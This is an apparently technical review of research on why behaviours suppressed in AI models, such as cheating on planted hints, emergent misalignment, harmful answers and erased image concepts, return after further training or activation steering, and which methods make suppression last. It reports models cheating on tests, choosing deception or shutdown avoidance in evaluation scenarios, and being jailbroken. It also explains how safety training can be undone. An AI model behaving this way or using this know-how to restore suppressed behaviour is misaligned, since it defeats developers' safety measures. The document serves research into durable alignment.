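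p(y|x) exp( r₁(x,y)/β₁ + r₂(x,y)/β₂ ).

An equally strong tilt in the opposite direction restores the base model exactly. If the unwanted behavior B has a base rate of 1%, the score gap is 2 and β = 0.1, the first tilt reduces B's probability to 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹, and the opposite tilt returns it to 1%. An opposite tilt half as strong raises it only to 4.6 × 10⁻⁷. No tilt can undo exact conditioning, which sets B's probability to zero, but a softmax network never assigns a probability of exactly zero.

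If the second score is unrelated to B, unwanted and acceptable replies have the same average weight, and the odds of B don't change. A score that favors compliance over refusal can raise those odds even if the training data contains nothing harmful.

The formula gives the endpoint of the second stage but not the number of updates needed to reach it. That number also depends on the weights.

### Same outputs, different recovery

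In an experiment with rewritten weights, Rosati and colleagues showed that how quickly a suppressed behavior returns can change while the model's outputs stay the same. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found the same thing when they trained a model to imitate a retain-only model.

Researchers trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. From its outputs, the bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model.

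A third network helps explain the difference. It started from random weights, learned to copy the same English-only outputs, and then learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. An arithmetic experiment, where the goal was to keep addition and subtraction but forget multiplication and division, gave the same result. The KL divergences were not exactly zero, so small differences in outputs might have contributed. But both copies had nearly the same outputs, and only the one that started from the bilingual model's weights recovered quickly.

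### Why suppression can take longer than recovery

Even without hidden knowledge in the weights, a suppressed behavior can return much faster than it was suppressed. A calculation made for this report shows this using the earlier example of two outputs, each with its own softmax score. The probability of the unwanted output is b.

Training on the acceptable output lowers the log-odds of the unwanted one at a rate of 2b per unit of training time. As under on-policy reinforcement learning, b is then about 1/(2T) after time T. Training on the unwanted output raises its log-odds at a rate of 2(1 − b), which is close to 2 when b is small. Starting from b₀, it takes a time of

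½ [ 1 + log( (1 − b₀)/b₀ ) − b₀/(1 − b₀) ]

to bring b back to 50%. The table uses the same learning rate in both directions.

| Unwanted output suppressed from 50% to | Time to suppress it | Time to return to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 500 | 4.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 500,000 | 7.4 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 500,000,000 | 10.9 |

A thousand times as much suppression training adds about 3.5 units to the recovery time. Real networks adjust shared weights, not separate scores, so these times don't predict how long recovery would take in them. But ordinary gradient training would produce rapid recovery whenever the new data consists of the unwanted behavior.

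In this calculation, b alone determines how training proceeds. A more strongly suppressed model must first reach the value of b at which a less suppressed one started, so it stays behind. If the more suppressed model overtakes the other in an experiment, something besides b must differ between them.

### The elasticity account

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behavior, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. The desired behavior was writing positive film reviews in one task and answering safely in the other. Models trained on more examples of the desired behavior started out better, but they declined faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed.

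Ji and colleagues call this tendency elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a compressor of its training data, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. They consider a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and an even smaller third dataset that disturbs the model. Under an assumption about how probability is spread over the texts, they prove that compression of the alignment data worsens faster than compression of the pretraining data, by a factor on the order of the ratio of their sizes. If there were 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, compression of the alignment data would worsen roughly 1,000 times as fast. They compare the pretraining and alignment datasets to two springs in series, where the weaker spring stretches more.

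The theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets pooled in proportion to their sizes, whereas real fine-tuning comes after pretraining. Pooling would make alignment almost useless, since adding 10,000 examples without B to a million in which B has a 1% share would lower that share only to 0.99%. In practice, fine-tuning on far less data has much larger effects, so the theorem's size ratio is a poor guide to how quickly those effects fade.

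In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones (backward). Training backward gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the margin was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 for Llama 2 7B on one dataset). Loss also depends on how predictable the texts are, so if earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable replies, training on them would give a lower loss even without any tendency to return to earlier behavior.

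The initial decline was faster in larger Qwen models, which were tested at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues interpret this as stronger elasticity, but larger models usually learn faster from any data, including data that shows the unwanted behavior. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the elasticity account and argues that the training examples most likely to trigger reversion are the ones that differ most from the aligned model's predictions.

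Training on unrelated examples is a better test of whether a model tends to revert than training on opposite examples, because unrelated data doesn't directly teach the old behavior. Opposite examples would weaken a behavior whether or not the model had that tendency.

### When unrelated training restores the behavior

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran this test on four language models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They pretrained the models with different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems, then gave all four the same post-training on instructions, preferences and safety. Finally, they trained the models on about 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. At several points, they measured how often each model chose the misaligned action in scenarios about matters such as deception and avoiding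 shutdown.

The models mostly kept the rates they had after post-training. None returned to its rate from the end of pretraining, and Tice and colleagues concluded that they had found no elasticity in this setting. The dataset sizes fit the theorem's assumptions reasonably well. Pretraining used about 550 billion tokens, roughly 140 times the 4 billion or so used in supervised post-training. The final stage used less than a fifth as many tokens as supervised post-training.

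The result is consistent with the overtaking that Ji and colleagues observed, because their second stage trained the opposite behavior. But it is evidence against a general pull toward the pretraining distribution. That evidence is limited because post-training changed some of the models only a little, so there was little to reverse. Post-training had slightly increased misalignment in the model pretrained on positive AI stories, so elasticity would have made that model better behaved.

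Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that models became less safe after unrelated training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on safe replies, then on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Among models at the same safety level, the safety rate fell faster in those trained on less varied safe replies. The least varied dataset used a single fixed refusal template.

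Their theory explains why variety could matter. Let S be the probability of an acceptable reply. In the simplest case, each reply is a single token, no token is both acceptable and unwanted, and training on one token doesn't affect the scores of others except through softmax. A small step of supervised training then changes S in proportion to

S(1 − S) [ Σ (Aᵢ − Uᵢ) Dᵢ − S Σ Aᵢ² + (1 − S) Σ Uᵢ² ],

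where Aᵢ is the probability of token i among acceptable replies, Uᵢ is its probability among unwanted ones, and Dᵢ is its share of the training data. Huang and colleagues call the first term in the brackets the driving force and the other two together the rebound force.

Suppose S is 0.9, the model has five equally likely unwanted replies, and the new data contains none of the model's acceptable or unwanted replies. The driving force is then zero. If the model always refuses in the same words, Σ Aᵢ² is 1 and the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.88. If it has ten equally likely refusals, Σ Aᵢ² is 0.1 and the rebound force is −0.07. The forces differ because a training step lowers the score of each reply missing from the data in proportion to its current probability, so a single dominant refusal loses the most.

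This expression has no term for the pretraining distribution. The force depends on the current model, and it can weaken bad behavior as well as good. Huang and colleagues confirmed that it can weaken bad behavior in a study of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. A few steps of training on benign replies removed most of the misalignment.

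The variety of the safety training might also explain why the two studies of unrelated training got different results. Tice and colleagues used about 150,000 safety examples from several sources, within a mixture of more than two million conversations, while the models that lost safety fastest had learned a single template. This is only a plausible explanation, because the studies differ in many other ways, including how they measured alignment.

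In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a behavior, trained its opposite, and then trained the original behavior again. They started the third stage from checkpoints whose scores were close to the original model's. Models trained longer on the behavior in the first stage relearned it faster in the third. This held for safety, film-review sentiment and emergent misalignment. In the emergent misalignment case, models that appeared realigned became broadly misaligned again after a few training steps.

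The checkpoints had similar scores, so this experiment also shows that a behavior's average rate doesn't determine how quickly it returns. It is weaker evidence than the Korean experiment because the researchers matched only the average, not the full output distributions. They also didn't measure the two forces, which would be intractable in models this large, so the results support only the theory's qualitative predictions.

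### Training on more of the states that lead to the behavior

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to make suppression last. They first trained models to misbehave, so that they knew what they were removing. Some models cheated on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. Others, trained to write insecure code, gave harmful answers to a wide range of questions.

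PEARL, a method from He and colleagues, is a version of GRPO with a KL penalty. Ordinary GRPO generates every reply from the beginning. PEARL also generates some from partway through bad answers that the misbehaving model wrote earlier, and it rewards the model for recovering. He and colleagues argue that later training on bad examples leads through these intermediate states, which ordinary on-policy training hardly covers. The idea extends Qi and colleagues' fix for shallow safety training.

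The table gives the cheating rates of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, before and after further training. Here, the model cheats when it answers correctly without the hint but switches to the planted answer with it. The odds columns are original calculations from the reported rates.

| Method | After suppression | After 2,000 cheating examples | Odds multiplied by | After 6,000 reasoning examples | Odds multiplied by |
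|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 8.8 | 11.1% | 2.0 |
| Supervised recovery from bad openings | 8.4% | 35.4% | 6.0 | – | – |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 8.1 | 12.4% | 2.0 |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 14 | 4.1% | 2.1 |

PEARL had the lowest cheating rate in every column. But unrelated reasoning data doubled the odds of cheating for all three methods tested on it, and cheating examples raised the odds at least as much for PEARL as for the others. So PEARL's advantage on this task seems to come from stronger initial suppression, and there is no sign that cheating returned more slowly. The estimate of 14 is rough because the starting rate of 2.0% has a standard deviation of 0.7 points and could be off by a third. After 2,000 examples, the PEARL model still cheated less often than the original GPT-OSS-20B, which cheated 26.1% of the time.

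The results for broad misalignment are better evidence that covering more states makes suppression last. Training on 18,000 examples of insecure code raised the share of misaligned answers from 3.8% to 14.8% after supervised suppression, from 3.2% to 6.3% after GRPO, and from 1.0% to 1.7% after PEARL. The odds of a misaligned answer therefore grew by factors of 4.4, 2.1 and 1.7, respectively. Both GRPO and PEARL began with a short supervised stage.

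He and colleagues also compared GRPO and PEARL without the supervised stage, with each generating 24 replies per prompt. GRPO started all 24 from the beginning, and its misalignment rate after training on the insecure code was 1.50%, or about 12 of 800 test answers. PEARL started 8 from the beginning and 16 partway through bad answers, and its rate was 0.12%, or about 1 of 800. In the main comparison, three other models used as judges also rated PEARL the most durable.

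Covering more states did not always help. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, models trained with supervised fine-tuning and with PEARL both cheated about 7.5% of the time after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000, the supervised fine-tuned model cheated much less than the PEARL model. He et al. attribute this to supervised training data that targeted the hint directly, which developers can write only if they know what triggers the behavior.

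Unrelated training can also reduce a behavior further. After supervised suppression, training on reasoning data lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 3.6% to 0.9%. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO had failed to suppress cheating, leaving a rate of 74.8%, and training on the same kind of data lowered it to 5.2%.

PEARL had little effect on accuracy. On questions without hints, GPT-OSS-20B answered 58.7% correctly after PEARL removed cheating, compared with 57.5% for the original model. After PEARL removed broad misalignment, the model answered 53.3% correctly, compared with 55.2% for the original in that test. The method needs a set of bad answers to start from and a judge that can recognize them.

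### Editing the model's internals

Fine-tuning suppresses a behavior by changing many weights slightly. A more targeted approach is to find and remove the part of the network that produces the behavior.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical replies twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. The difference between the model's internal activations in the two cases gave a few directions that represent what kind of speaker the model is imitating. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%.

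Editing the weights after training did not work. In one test, Nadaf removed the directions from selected weights of a misaligned model, then added those directions to its activations at increasing strengths. The edited and unedited models both began to favor misaligned answers at a strength of 0.15, and the edited model's response grew slightly faster as the strength increased. About 97% of the signal that Nadaf could extract from the edited model lay within the directions the edit was meant to clear.

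This intervention changed the model's activations without further training, so the 0.15 doesn't measure how much training the edit would withstand. The edit was also unlikely to work, because the edited part of the weights overlapped with the direction of misalignment only about as much as expected by chance, and a better-chosen edit might do more. Adding the directions to the original model, which had never been trained on bad data, also made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. A model's response to such an addition therefore doesn't prove that it had learned the behavior and kept it.

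Removing the directions during fine-tuning also had a drawback. The model stopped giving the bad advice in the training data as well as the broader harmful answers. That would suit a developer who wanted neither, but it leaves open whether the intervention removed misalignment specifically or the ability to imitate any bad character. Blocking the same directions in the weight updates, but not in the activations, made no real difference to misalignment, which was 26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it.

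In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) had more success with a much smaller edit. They looked for weights that contribute to harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Zeroing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion parameters, greatly reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks.

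Weights chosen for one kind of harm, such as malware, also affected unrelated kinds, such as hate speech. This separation was much clearer in models with safety training than in their pretrained versions. In OLMo 3 checkpoints, the separation extended beyond refusal only after preference training began. So safety training does more than add a refusal at the start of a reply.

The pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned them on a few harmful examples, most of their ability to write harmful answers returned, though some of the new answers looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content. Pruning therefore seems to remove part of the process that turns knowledge into an answer, while leaving the knowledge largely in place. The main side effects of pruning were worse instruction following and more refusals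 of harmless requests, for example about personal finance.

The same technique made emergent misalignment less likely when the researchers applied it before fine-tuning on bad data. The models still learned to give bad advice on the topic they were trained on, but they generalized it less to other topics. Nadaf's intervention, by contrast, removed both the narrow bad advice and its generalization.

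### What remains in erased image models

For image models, most evidence comes from tests that leave the erased model's weights unchanged. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe earlier work in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*. *When Are Concepts Erased from Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes models that avoid a concept they could still draw from models that can no longer draw it. It tests models by supplying parts of an image, disturbing the denoising process, or guiding that process with a classifier. In *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), light fine-tuning was enough to restore erased behavior.

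We would expect the first possibility when a network is trained to reproduce negative guidance, since the network could keep what it has already learned and learn only to shift its outputs away from the concept.

Shi and colleagues tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They compared the internal activations of the original and erased models on pairs of prompts that differed only in the target concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a small number of active features, to find features that responded to the concept in the original model but responded less after erasure. They then added a fixed combination of about 30 of these features while the erased model generated images of new scenes.

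The table gives the share of images in which a detector found the erased concept after this intervention. Without it, the rate was close to zero because the researchers included only cases where erasure had worked. Adding random features of the same size produced a rate of at most 6% in these cases. A dash marks a pair that the researchers could not test.

| Concept | Erased Stable Diffusion, cross-attention | Erased Stable Diffusion, other layers | UCE | MACE |
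|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74% | 10% | 76% | 62% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nudity | 71% | 48% | 59% | 77% |
| Van Gogh's style | 12% | 0% | 15% | – |
| Pikachu | 9% | 3% | 0% | 6% |

Of 67 testable pairs of concept and method, 40 met the researchers' standard for recovery. These were 26 of the 28 pairs involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving styles, characters or logos. A negative result applies only to the features and strengths the researchers tried. For some painters, including Van Gogh and Monet, a simpler intervention using the average difference in activations brought back brushwork that the sparse features had not.

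The count of 40 is probably higher than a new test would produce. The researchers ran two versions of the audit, counted a pair if either succeeded, and settled on their procedure after seeing some of the test results. In a fresh test of cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for random features. The difference of 15 percentage points was below the 20 they had required. The same comparison for one dog breed on a newer model, FLUX, gave 11 of 48 and 8 of 48.

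Detectors can also respond to fragments, such as fur without an animal. When three people judged a sample of cat images, 10 of 20 showed a recognizable cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for random features.

Like Nadaf's added directions, the intervention supplies information taken from the original model, and it can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The audit therefore shows that many erased models can still turn that signal into an image, but it can't measure how much they retained or how many training steps would bring the concept back. A retain-only image model given the same signal would be a useful comparison.

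### Filtering, retraining and distillation

Changing the base model avoids the problem of leftover weights but costs more. The most direct way is to filter the unwanted material out of the pretraining data and train from scratch. Tice and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* (2025) and later work as evidence that rigorous filtering can leave a model ignorant of chosen technical topics.

A model trained on filtered data can still learn the filtered topic from new examples. In the comparison by Rosati and colleagues, the filtered model needed only a fifth more updates than the unfiltered one to do so. Filtering can remove prior knowledge that would speed up this learning, but how much protection that gives depends on how much there is to learn.

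Filtering also requires someone to decide which documents to remove. Tice and colleagues used a list of keywords to remove discussion of AI, and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. Before post-training, the model trained on the filtered data chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained on unfiltered data.

Adding text worked better than removing it. When stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems made up about 1% of the training data, the rate fell to 9%. In the odds formula, this divides the base odds by about 8, the same reduction as a tilt with Δ/β = 2.1. After post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was still 9%, compared with 34% for the model trained without the added text. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

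Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Developers may not need a full run, because adding 500 million tokens of positive text at the end of pretraining gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from adding ten times as much throughout.

These models still had a low rate of misalignment after the 728 million tokens of unrelated training, but not after much narrower training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four versions on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Every version became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mixture consistently prevented this.

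Distillation, in which a new network learns to copy another's outputs, needs much less labeling than filtering the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues first used standard unlearning methods to suppress a model's ability to use Korean or to multiply and divide, with labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. They then trained a randomly initialized network to copy the suppressed model's outputs on unlabeled text. The copies resisted relearning much better than the suppressed models, and in some cases nearly as well as models trained on perfectly filtered data.

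The copy is trained to match the suppressed model's outputs, so its resistance to relearning the behavior comes from starting with new weights. How well the copy works also depends on the model it copies. One unlearning method left the arithmetic model with 62% accuracy on the problems to keep and 6.8% on those to forget, while the best method left it with 80% and 1.3%. The copy made from the first model was less resistant than the copy made from the second.

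Training a new network from scratch takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried modifying the suppressed model. Their method, UNDO, damages the model by shrinking its weights and adding random noise, then repairs it by distillation. More damage makes relearning slower, but the repair then takes more computing. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and UNDO used 60–80% of the computing that retraining took.

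That comparison comes from small models and skills that are easy to separate, such as two languages. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also improved resistance to relearning on a benchmark of knowledge related to dangerous weapons, which is closer to what developers would want to remove. Developers already commonly use distillation to make cheaper models, so one who plans to distill anyway could run the unlearning step first at little extra cost.
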